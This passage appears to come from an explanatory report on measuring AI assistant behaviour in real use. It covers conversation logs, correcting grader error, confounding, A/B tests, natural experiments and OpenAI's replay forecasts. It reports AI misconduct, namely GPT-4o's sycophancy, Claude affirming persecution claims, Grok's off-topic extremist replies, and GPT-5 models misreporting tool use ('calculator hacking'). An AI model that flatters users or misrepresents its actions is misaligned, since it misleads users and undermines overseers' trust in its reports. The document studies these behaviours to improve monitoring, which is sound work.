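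WildChat users typed into a chatbot separate from ChatGPT, which sent their messages to OpenAI's models through the API, so the collection can't show the effects of ChatGPT's memory, shopping tools or ads. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers, and probably attracted a particular kind of user. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more attempts to test what models can do in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations. *WildVis* (2024) also shows a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models but records little about the users. Neither collection includes people using assistants built by shops or banks, or people unwilling to let strangers read their chats.

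Following one person over time is harder still. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links conversations in a larger release of WildChat by internet address. After removing 3,099 addresses that averaged more than 200 conversations each, it has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. Addresses don't reliably identify people, because a whole office can share one and a person can have several. The paper also drops everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like ordinary conversation. An analyst who kept the later data might mistake automated traffic for a sudden change in what people ask.

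Researchers narrow these collections further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations, keeps the 478,498 in English, removes immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, and samples 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions are reasonable for studying failures in ordinary use, but an immediate refusal can also be a failure, and a failure rate from this sample leaves those out.

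Volunteers can download their conversations and donate them to researchers. The answers in these histories reflect the real product's memory and hidden instructions. But volunteers can hold back embarrassing conversations, and a user's download won't normally include the operator's system prompt or details of its commissions.

### When most of the flags are false

Suppose again that 35 of every 100,000 conversations contain a sales pitch disguised as medical advice. The grader flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99.9% of the other conversations (its specificity). On average, it catches 31.5 of the 35 cases, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 99,965 conversations, or about 100. About three-quarters of the roughly 131 flags are therefore false.

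*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation between the flagged rate $p$ and the true rate $\theta$, with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.001315 + 0.999 - 1}{0.999 + 0.9 - 1} \approx 0.00035$$

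This correction recovers the 35 per 100,000 only because the error rates in the example are exact. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set of conversations labelled by people. For rare behaviours the set has to be very large, because a small change in specificity greatly changes the result. If the specificity were 99.87%, the same 131 flags would imply a true rate below 2 per 100,000, and if it were 99.95%, about 91. Measuring the specificity to within 0.03 percentage points would require about 43,000 labelled harmless conversations. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the correction can also give a negative rate when the grader flags fewer conversations than its assumed false-positive rate would produce.

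Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is vulnerable to this problem. They checked their grader against one person's 350 ratings of 50 conversations. It gave exactly the same severity 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but neither figure measures how often it rates a conversation as severe when it isn't. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out a 1% rate of such errors. If the grader wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the 1,140 cases.

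They also found a clear type of false alarm. One label was meant for users who treat the AI as an authority over them, but among 539 conversations with that label, the second most common pattern was the user acting as the AI's master. In a test, the screening model also missed cases, dropping about 12% of the conversations that the full grader rated moderate or severe. The summaries of flagged conversations, in which Claude answers claims of persecution with "CONFIRMED", suggest that the behaviour is real. But its rate could be well above or below 0.076%, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

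When a behaviour is rare, it is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. If they read all 131 and confirm 31, the sample contains at least 31 cases. Cases the grader missed are much harder to find. Even if people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and found no cases, the rate among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as 100 per 100,000.

For common behaviours, a small human-labelled sample can correct the grader directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one such method, PPI++:

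$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the small sample in which people saw the behaviour, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same sample that the grader flagged, and $\hat p_{\text{test}}$ is the share it flagged in the rest of the logs. Suppose people find pushy recommendations in 18% of 500 shopping conversations, and the grader flags 22% of those 500 and 24% of the other conversations. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $18 + (24 - 22) = 20\%$. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the grader is nearly useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The 500 conversations have to be a random sample of the logs being studied. If the behaviour occurs in only 35 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample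 of 500 would most likely contain no cases.

The grader error rates measured for a Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle be reused on other data, if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, uses a calibration set built around AI-written reviews to correct comparisons between human ones. It describes the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested. That assumption may well be false between operators. For example, a grader that mistakes cheerful sales language for pressure will raise more false alarms for operators who write that way, so part of the difference it finds between operators will be grader error.

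A grader can also miss most defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader checking AI agents that carry out transactions recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns that people had found, and in one case it flagged nothing. A count of zero stays zero when divided by the detection rate to correct for missed defects, so a report of no problems from such a grader is very weak evidence about the true rate.

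### Operators who sell attract people who buy

Suppose a developer has logs from many shopping assistants built on its model, and half of the conversations took place under sales instructions. An analyst wants to know whether these instructions make the assistant more likely to recommend a partner's product. In these invented figures, the users of the two groups differ:

| | Sales instructions | No sales instructions |
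|---|---|---|
| User is ready to buy | 50% of 8,000 | 40% of 2,000 |
| User is only browsing | 20% of 2,000 | 10% of 8,000 |
| All conversations | 44% | 16% |

The raw difference in how often the assistant recommends partner products, with and without sales instructions, is 28 points. But operators who write sales instructions also attract people who want to buy, and the assistant recommends partner products to buyers more often even without those instructions. When buyers and browsers are compared separately, the difference is 10 points in each group. The other 18 points come from the mix of users.

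With matching, the analyst pairs each conversation under sales instructions with a similar request made without them, and averages the differences in outcome. With weighting, she keeps all the conversations but counts some more than others. She estimates $e(x)$, the probability that a conversation with features $x$ took place under sales instructions, then weights each conversation with the instructions by $1/e(x)$ and each one without them by $1/(1-e(x))$. For buyers $e$ is 0.8, so the 8,000 buyers with the instructions get a weight of 1.25 and the 2,000 without them a weight of 5. The groups with and without the instructions then each count as 10,000 buyers and, by the same calculation, 10,000 browsers. The weighted rates are 35% and 25%, so the difference is again 10 percentage points.

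Both methods rely on the assumption that, among users who look alike in the logs, operators with and without sales instructions don't differ in any other way that affects recommendations. This is often doubtful. An operator that writes sales instructions may also use a price tool that covers only its partners, and matching on the user's request does not correct for this. The methods also need conversations of each type in both groups. If every mattress seller uses sales instructions, there are no mattress conversations without them to use as a comparison. As with test accounts, 20,000 conversations from 12 operators are closer to 12 independent data points than to 20,000.

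Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing conversations over time. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Risky topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased within those topics too. Other possible contributors are the new models, a change in who leaves ratings, and users becoming more willing to disclose personal troubles. The rise was spread over several months, whereas a new model alone might have produced a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

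### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An analyst can't adjust for something the logs don't record, but she can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain her result. One measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed for medical research in 2017. It uses the ratio of the two adjusted rates, here $35/25 = 1.4$:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.4 + \sqrt{1.4 \times 0.4} \approx 2.15$$

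Suppose the hidden cause is a price tool limited to partners. To explain the whole result, the tool would have to be about 2.15 times as common in conversations with sales instructions as in those without, and also make a partner recommendation about 2.15 times as likely. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. The analyst should repeat the calculation for the lower end of her margin of error. If that end is a ratio of 1.1, the E-value falls to 1.43, and a fairly weak hidden cause could leave her unable to rule out zero effect.

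The value of 2.15 is reassuring only if a hidden cause that strong is implausible. In this example, readiness to buy was four times as common under sales instructions and made a recommendation at least 2.5 times as likely. A second, unrecorded cause of that strength could account for all 10 points. A restricted price tool could easily have such an effect, so the analyst should ask the operators about their tools before reporting that the instructions are responsible.

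### Why the user's later messages are a trap

Adjusting for everything in the transcript can create an effect that doesn't exist, because the assistant's earlier answers shaped what the user wrote later.

In another invented example, 1,000 users get an assistant with sales instructions and 1,000 get one without. Half the users in each group are thrifty, but the logs don't record which ones. The instructions make the first answer pushier but don't affect the final recommendation, which is the partner's mattress for 20% of thrifty users and 60% of the others. With the instructions, 90% of thrifty users and 50% of the others object to the price after the first answer. Without them, 50% of thrifty users and 10% of the others object.

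| | Sales instructions | No sales instructions |
|---|---|---|
| User objects to the price | 34.3% of 700 | 26.7% of 300 |
| User does not object | 53.3% of 300 | 45.7% of 700 |
| All users | 40% | 40% |

The true effect is zero, and a simple comparison of all users gives that result. An analyst who compares only users who objected finds an effect of 7.6 points, and she finds the same effect among those who didn't object. Someone who objects to a mild first answer is probably thrifty, whereas many kinds of people object to a hard sell. When she splits users by whether they objected, she is therefore comparing a thriftier group with a less thrifty one.

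Adjusting for later messages can also hide a real effect. A pushy first answer might lead the user to ask where she can buy the Larkfield, and the assistant might then link to a partner's shop. Her question is then part of how the instructions led to the link, and comparing only users who asked it would remove this part of the effect. The analyst should therefore adjust for the user's opening request and other factors fixed before the first answer.

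This limits what Sharma and colleagues' comparisons within topics can show. A conversation may begin with a work email and turn to the user's marriage because Claude asked how she was feeling, in which case the topic label partly reflects Claude's behaviour. Signs of vulnerability do too, since people disclose more to an assistant that encourages them to. If memory is on, even the user's opening message may reflect an answer Claude gave last month. An analyst would need information from before the user's first conversation with the assistant to be sure that it had not influenced the variables being adjusted for.

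## Live experiments and abrupt changes in the product

An analyst who works from logs has to assume that users who look alike in the logs are alike. The price-comparison company can avoid that assumption because it decides who gets which version of its shopping assistant. It can run an A/B test, in which it splits its users at random, deletes the partner line from the system prompt for one half, and compares how often the assistant recommends the Larkfield to each half.

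### What a randomised live test measures

Software randomly assigns each account to version A or version B and keeps it there for the whole test. It assigns accounts rather than conversations because an assistant with memory could carry the effect of one version into a conversation under the other. The company then records an outcome for each user and compares the averages for the two versions.

Suppose 20,000 users in each half ask for a mattress, and the assistant recommends the Larkfield to 30% of them with the partner line and 20% without it. The effect is 10 points, with a margin of error of

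$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20{,}000} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

Because the line was assigned to users at random, the two halves are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. The users, prices and retrieved pages are also real, so the company doesn't have to work out how a laboratory effect would carry over to its product.

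Detecting changes in rare behaviours requires much larger tests. Suppose a new version doubles the rate at which the assistant disguises a sales pitch as medical advice, from 35 to 70 in every 100,000 conversations. The company would need about 67,000 conversations under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it labelled every conversation correctly.

Only someone who controls part of the served system can run such a test. OpenAI could keep ads off a random share of Free accounts for a year and compare the answers. This would test its claim that ads don't influence answers much better than an outsider could with test accounts.

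Outsiders can run randomised experiments by changing what happens in the user's browser. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain* describes how Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen did this with Google's AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a Chrome extension that hid the overviews for one group, left Google unchanged for another, and sent a third to AI Mode. Where overviews appeared, they reduced clicks on unpaid links by 38%, but people who saw them were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't. A later article by Agarwal and Sen, *How To Preserve the Online Information Ecosystem*, gives the reduction as 39.8%. The AI Mode results are less reliable because more people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

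A similar extension could hide the ad cards in ChatGPT. That would show how seeing an ad changes what people click or ask next, but the extension couldn't remove a line about a partner from a system prompt or undo a change in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of ChatGPT shows that a company can run a randomised test, get a favourable result and still make the wrong decision. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Users soon complained that the new version praised poor ideas and endorsed harmful ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

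In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on May 2, it wrote that its pre-release offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. No evaluation tracked sycophancy in deployment. OpenAI went by the favourable results and released the model.

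The A/B test compared the whole update with the old model. According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Separate tests of each change would miss such an interaction. Testing three changes in every combination would require eight versions of the model, each trained separately if the changes are in training.

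The choice of metric was probably a bigger problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used those ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. If people like flattery at first, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and a test that counts ratings will then show an improvement. A larger test would only have measured that improvement more precisely. Sharma and colleagues later found that users gave more thumbs-ups to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one product.

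Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. That is fair with hindsight, but testers may also feel that a harmless update is slightly off, and delaying every such release would hold back some good ones. OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' unease by having a grader measure sycophancy in conversations from both halves of the A/B test.

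OpenAI withdrew the update in two stages. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old model the next day. An outsider who compared Saturday's answers with Monday's would have measured the new prompt's effect on the new model, and might have mistaken it for the effect of the rollback. A reversal can still be useful evidence, because if a behaviour appears with an update and disappears when the company removes it, any other explanation has to involve something that came and went on the same dates. But this reversal removed all the changes together, so it doesn't identify which of them contributed to the flattery.

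OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early.

### Comparing changes when nobody randomised

A product can also change for only some users without those users being chosen at random. When ads began in ChatGPT, they appeared on the Free plan but not the Plus plan. An auditor with accounts on both plans can treat this as a natural experiment, meaning a change she didn't make that affects only some users. In an invented example, she records how often ChatGPT's mattress answers recommend a brand that advertises.

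| | Before ads | After ads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (gains ads) | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| Plus (no ads) | 24% | 28% | +4 points |

If she looked only at the Free plan, she would conclude that ads raised the rate by 7 points. If she compared the plans only after the launch, she would conclude that they lowered it by 1. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the change on Plus from the change on Free:

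$$(27 - 20) - (28 - 24) = 3 \text{ points}$$

The subtraction removes any constant difference between the plans, such as richer users on Plus, and any change that affects both equally, such as a mattress maker's new website. It also adds uncertainty, because the estimate combines four rates. If each rate has a margin of error of ±2 points, the margin for the result is ±4 points, and she couldn't rule out an effect of zero.

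The estimate is valid only under the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without ads, the rate on Free would have changed by the same amount as the rate on Plus. With $Y(0)$ for the rate without ads, this is

$$Y(0)_{\text{Free, after}} - Y(0)_{\text{Free, before}} = Y(0)_{\text{Plus, after}} - Y(0)_{\text{Plus, before}}$$

No one can observe the first term, because Free did get ads. The auditor can check whether the two plans moved together in the months before the launch, but even if they did, they may have diverged afterwards for another reason. She must also decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. The rate on Plus rose by a sixth. If the rate on Free would also have risen by a sixth without ads, it would have reached 23.3%, and the effect of ads would be 3.7 points instead of 3.

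The assumption could easily fail in ChatGPT. People on different plans use it differently, so a new shopping feature might change the answers on one plan more than on the other. Users can also switch plans. If keen shoppers pay for Plus to escape the ads, the mix of users changes on both plans, and the average answer may change too, even if ChatGPT would still give each person the same advice. OpenAI could account for switching by counting each user under the plan they had before the launch.

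The plans may also run different models. Suppose OpenAI gave Plus a new model in the same month that recommended advertised brands 3 points less often than the old one. Without the new model, the rate on Plus would have risen by 7 points, as it did on Free, and the estimated effect of ads would be zero. An update to both plans can cause the same problem if it affects them differently, for instance because only one of them has a particular tool.

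Some commercial influence would cancel out even if the trends were parallel. If advertising revenue led OpenAI to train its models to recommend products more often, and both plans used those models, the answers would change on both plans and the auditor would subtract the effect she was looking for. A randomised comparison between Free users with and without ads would also miss it.

#### How much the comparison group matters

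Two studies of other product launches got very different results when the researchers changed the comparison. *Answering Without Referring*, by Qiaoni Shi, Kai Zhu and Kai Gu of Bocconi University (July 2026, according to PPC Land), examines how ordinary web searches changed when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to more people. Paying users got it in October 2024, free users with an account that December, and people without an account in February 2025.

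Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* reports that households with access made 9.4% fewer searches than similar households that had never used ChatGPT or Claude. When the researchers compared two groups that both already used ChatGPT, the fall was 4.9%. They thought the larger figure might partly reflect the kind of people who take up AI. A comparison of Free and Plus users could have the same problem, since people choose whether to pay.

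The other study, by Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan, estimated how Google's AI Overviews affected traffic to the English Wikipedia. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, early versions of the study counted daily page views and found a fall of about 15%. The current version counts monthly visits from search engines, uses the same articles in German and French for comparison, and finds a fall of about 5%. A further check against the Japanese edition over a shorter period shows a fall of 16.5%, but the researchers treat it only as support for the direction of the effect. Because the estimate varies this much with the comparison group, the study is better evidence that traffic fell than of how far it fell.

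### Did ads in ChatGPT reduce unpaid visits to shops?

Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze applied this method to ads in ChatGPT. Their working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, dated October 2026 and still under review, compares countries instead of plans. The ads began in the United States in February 2026 and reached eight more countries by early August. They did not reach the European Union until August 24, two days after the data end, so it serves as the comparison group.

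The data cover 1,898 online shops and nearly ten billion visits over 60 weeks. According to MediaNews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*, they come from the shops' Google Analytics accounts and were provided free by a company called Grips Intelligence. Kaiser is a scientific adviser to Grips, and the paper says the company had no influence on the research.

Kaiser and Schulze measured visits from the unpaid links in ChatGPT's answers relative to visits from unpaid search results to the same shops. This should remove changes that affect both, such as a holiday sale. Suppose that for every 10,000 search visits, visits from ChatGPT rose from 50 to 100 in the European Union and from 50 to 94 in the countries with ads. The estimated effect of ads would be a 6% fall, even though visits from ChatGPT had nearly doubled in those countries, because the fall is measured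 against what Kaiser and Schulze would have expected without ads.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* gives the fullest account of the results. In the first 13 weeks after the ads began, unpaid visits were 5.9% lower than expected, with a range from 12.6% lower to 1.2% higher, which includes no effect. Kaiser and Schulze then adjusted for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America than in Europe, which would have hidden part of any fall, and got estimated falls of 7.2% to 8.4%, with ranges that exclude zero. The press release, PRLeap's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), gives the overall result as about 6–8%.

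The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence that there was any fall now depends partly on it. The growth figures come from OpenAI's own index of regional adoption. If they include the months after the launch, ads may have affected them too, and the adjustment could remove part of the effect or distort it.

The check for parallel trends is more worrying. When Kaiser and Schulze combined the countries that got ads, they found no clear difference from the European Union before the launch, but four of the five groups of countries failed the test individually. The combined test also detected a difference in 49 of 100 simulated launches in which no ads ran. A well-calibrated test with the usual 5% threshold would do so in about five. Either countries often drift apart for unrelated reasons, or the test underestimates chance variation. Either way, a 6% shortfall could arise without ads more easily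 than the reported ranges suggest. There are 1,898 shops, but only nine countries got ads, and an event in one country can affect all its shops at once.

#### What else could explain the fall

If unpaid visits did fall after ads began, there are still several possible reasons.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ads took the clicks | Users clicked an ad where they would have clicked an unpaid link | Ads shown, and clicks on both kinds of link, in each conversation |
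| The answers changed | ChatGPT linked to fewer shops, or to different ones | Answers to the same questions with and without ads |
| Users changed | People asked fewer shopping questions or trusted the links less | Shopping conversations per user and clicks per link, by plan |
| Another update | A new model or shopping feature kept users inside ChatGPT | Dated logs of changes, by country and plan |
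| Europe was different | ChatGPT or search traffic grew at a different rate there for other reasons | Results by plan within each country, or from other countries without ads |
| The counting changed | Browsers or apps stopped passing on where a visit came from | The shops' raw server logs |

Only the second explanation would contradict OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence answers. Kaiser and Schulze can't test it, because their data don't show prompts, subscription plans or who saw an ad.

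The most useful missing data are probably users' subscription plans. American Plus users see no ads but share many of the other changes with Free users. If visits fell as much among Plus users, clicks lost to ads couldn't explain the drop. If visits fell only among Free and Go users, ads would be a much more likely cause, though the first three explanations would remain possible.

Even on plans with ads, many people don't see any. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of eligible American users saw an ad on a given day in March. MediaNews quotes a later estimate that 43.4% of eligible Americans see them. If 40% of the people who follow ChatGPT's links to shops had seen ads, and only they changed their behaviour, an overall fall of 6% would mean a 15% fall among them. With records of who saw ads, researchers could look for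 this larger fall directly.

Among the visitors who still came from unpaid links, the share who bought something changed by only 0.02 percentage points from 2.21%. If ads had drawn away the people readiest to buy, that share should have dropped. If ads had instead drawn away 6% of visitors, none of whom would have bought anything, the share would have risen only to 2.35%. The nearly unchanged share is therefore weak evidence against this second possibility unless the study could detect such a small rise.

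An earlier paper by Kaiser and Schulze, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, is easy to confuse with this one. It covers 973 shops between August 2024 and July 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, so it can't show their effect. In its data, the share of ChatGPT visitors who bought something was already rising, which is another reason not to rely on a simple before-and-after comparison.

The new paper also reports that shops earned $0.89 in revenue per US visit from a ChatGPT ad, against $2.45 from a paid search ad. Kaiser and Schulze call this comparison descriptive, since advertisers chose where to advertise, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*. They suggest that ChatGPT ads may be worth little to advertisers partly because the ads appear apart from the answer. If so, OpenAI has a financial reason to weaken the separation it promises users.

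### How much behaviour changes without a new model

Before-and-after comparisons are even harder to interpret if the behaviour often changes anyway. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such changes in ChatGPT for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper mainly about forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations. They used a grader to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, in about 1.3 million real conversations from the periods when ChatGPT ran four successive GPT-5 models.

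For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared how much its rate varied while ChatGPT ran one model with how much it changed from one model to the next, dividing the higher rate by the lower in both cases. At the median, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments. For the kinds of misbehaviour that varied most, above the 75th percentile, rates changed more between deployments.

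Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound this comparison. One model name may cover several versions of the deployed system, so they can't attribute the variation to changes in what users asked. Some of the variation must also be chance, particularly for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, a weekly sample of 100,000 could easily contain three cases one week and seven the next.

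An auditor should therefore compare any jump with the jumps that occur when no new model comes out. Suppose a grader flags excessive flattery in 40 of every 100,000 answers in the week before a release and 60 in the week after, or 1.5 times as many. The auditor also has records of 19 earlier week-to-week changes without a release, six of which were at least as large. Counting the release, 7 of the 20 changes are that large, so the rise is not unusual. If none of the earlier changes had been as large, the figure would be 1 in 20, which is some evidence that the release mattered. With fewer weeks of records, even that result would be weaker evidence.

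This check helps distinguish a real jump from ordinary variation, but it doesn't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt introduced on the same day. She needs the dated configuration log described earlier to do that.

### Grok's system prompt

Some changes are large and sudden enough to see without statistics. On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Ordinary variation couldn't plausibly explain this, but outsiders who had only the replies couldn't tell whether the cause was the system prompt, retrieval, further training or a rule that changed token scores.

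The public learned the cause because xAI disclosed it. The next day, the company said that someone had changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review changes to them.

Published prompts were less helpful in July, when Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on July 8, and many people thought it was the cause. But xAI later blamed an update, made on the night of July 7, to code that ran before the model. The update restored old instructions and was live for about 16 hours. An outsider using the published prompts would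 have found a plausible change at about the right time and could have missed the one xAI blamed.

xAI said that it found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system and running it again. Among them was an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post that Grok was answering, which could make it echo an extremist. This is better evidence than the timing alone, though it is still the company's own account. Because xAI quoted the lines, outsiders could partly check it by giving the same model the same posts with and without them.

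## Replaying recorded conversations with one thing changed

A replay takes a recorded conversation up to some point and generates the next response again under a changed model or setting. Giving Grok's model the same posts with and without the lines xAI quoted would be a small replay. The price-comparison company could take last week's mattress requests, delete the partner line and see what its assistant would have recommended, without showing the new answers to any customer. This combines real requests with much of the control of a laboratory test, but it works only if the company can recreate what the model read at the time.

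### The procedure, step by step

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each message and everything before it, called the prefix, and discard the old reply and whatever followed it. The new model then replies to each prefix in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.

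Next, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers then finalise the grader's instructions and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

$r(X \to Y)$ is the rate of a behaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ is the rate when the public uses $X$. Suppose the shopping assistant runs on $Y$ and the company is thinking of switching to $X$. It has $X$ answer 100,000 prefixes from $Y$'s logs, and the grader finds a sales pitch disguised as medical advice in 30 of the replies. Then $r(X \to Y)$ is 30 per 100,000, which is the forecast for $r(X)$. If the rate after the switch is 45 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

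Each forecast covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How good OpenAI's forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 behaviours were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results, and made those for the earlier models in retrospect.

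They compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the content behaviours. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

Replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the cases that the Challenging Prompts test also covered. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model scored zero on the test, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, replay got 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, Williams and colleagues report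 20 correct for replay and 16 for Challenging Prompts.

The forecasts of actual rates are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the published rates show that assuming no change from the previous model also gives a median error of about 1.5 times. Across all the models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the real rates, because inventing facts is far more common than unsafe advice about self-harm under every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

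The formal test gave no evidence that replay forecast better than the no-change assumption overall (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, and replay did worst against the no-change assumption on invented facts. Replay forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies and the no-change assumption forecast 268, which was GPT-5.2's rate. The real rate was 322. An earlier version of the analysis looked better for replay (p = 0.20) because GPT-5.2's rate had been mistranscribed as 74. Williams and colleagues corrected the error and reported the less favourable result.

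Replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The first figure overstates replay's advantage, because the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be. But replay can warn a developer that a behaviour is about to get worse, which is mostly what developers want and which the no-change assumption can never do.

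Replay's forecasts can also be badly wrong. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum with its browser tool and presents this as a web search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a team relying on the forecast would have expected a large drop, when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

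The audit for new misbehaviour has a better record, though it consists of one success with a fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document published with the model) has a section on forecasting harmful content by replay.

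### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay set-up differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it answer prefixes from its own conversations. The overall error is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

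The first ratio on the right compares replayed and real answers by the same model in the same population of conversations. Apart from chance, any gap between them comes from the set-up and is called the environment error. In the second ratio, the model and set-up stay the same and only the source of the prefixes changes, which gives the prefix error.

Suppose the forecast is 30 per 100,000, the real rate is 40, and replaying the new model on its own conversations gives 20. The environment error is 20/40 = 0.5, the prefix error is 30/20 = 1.5, and their product is 0.75. The forecast is only a quarter too low because two larger errors partly cancel.

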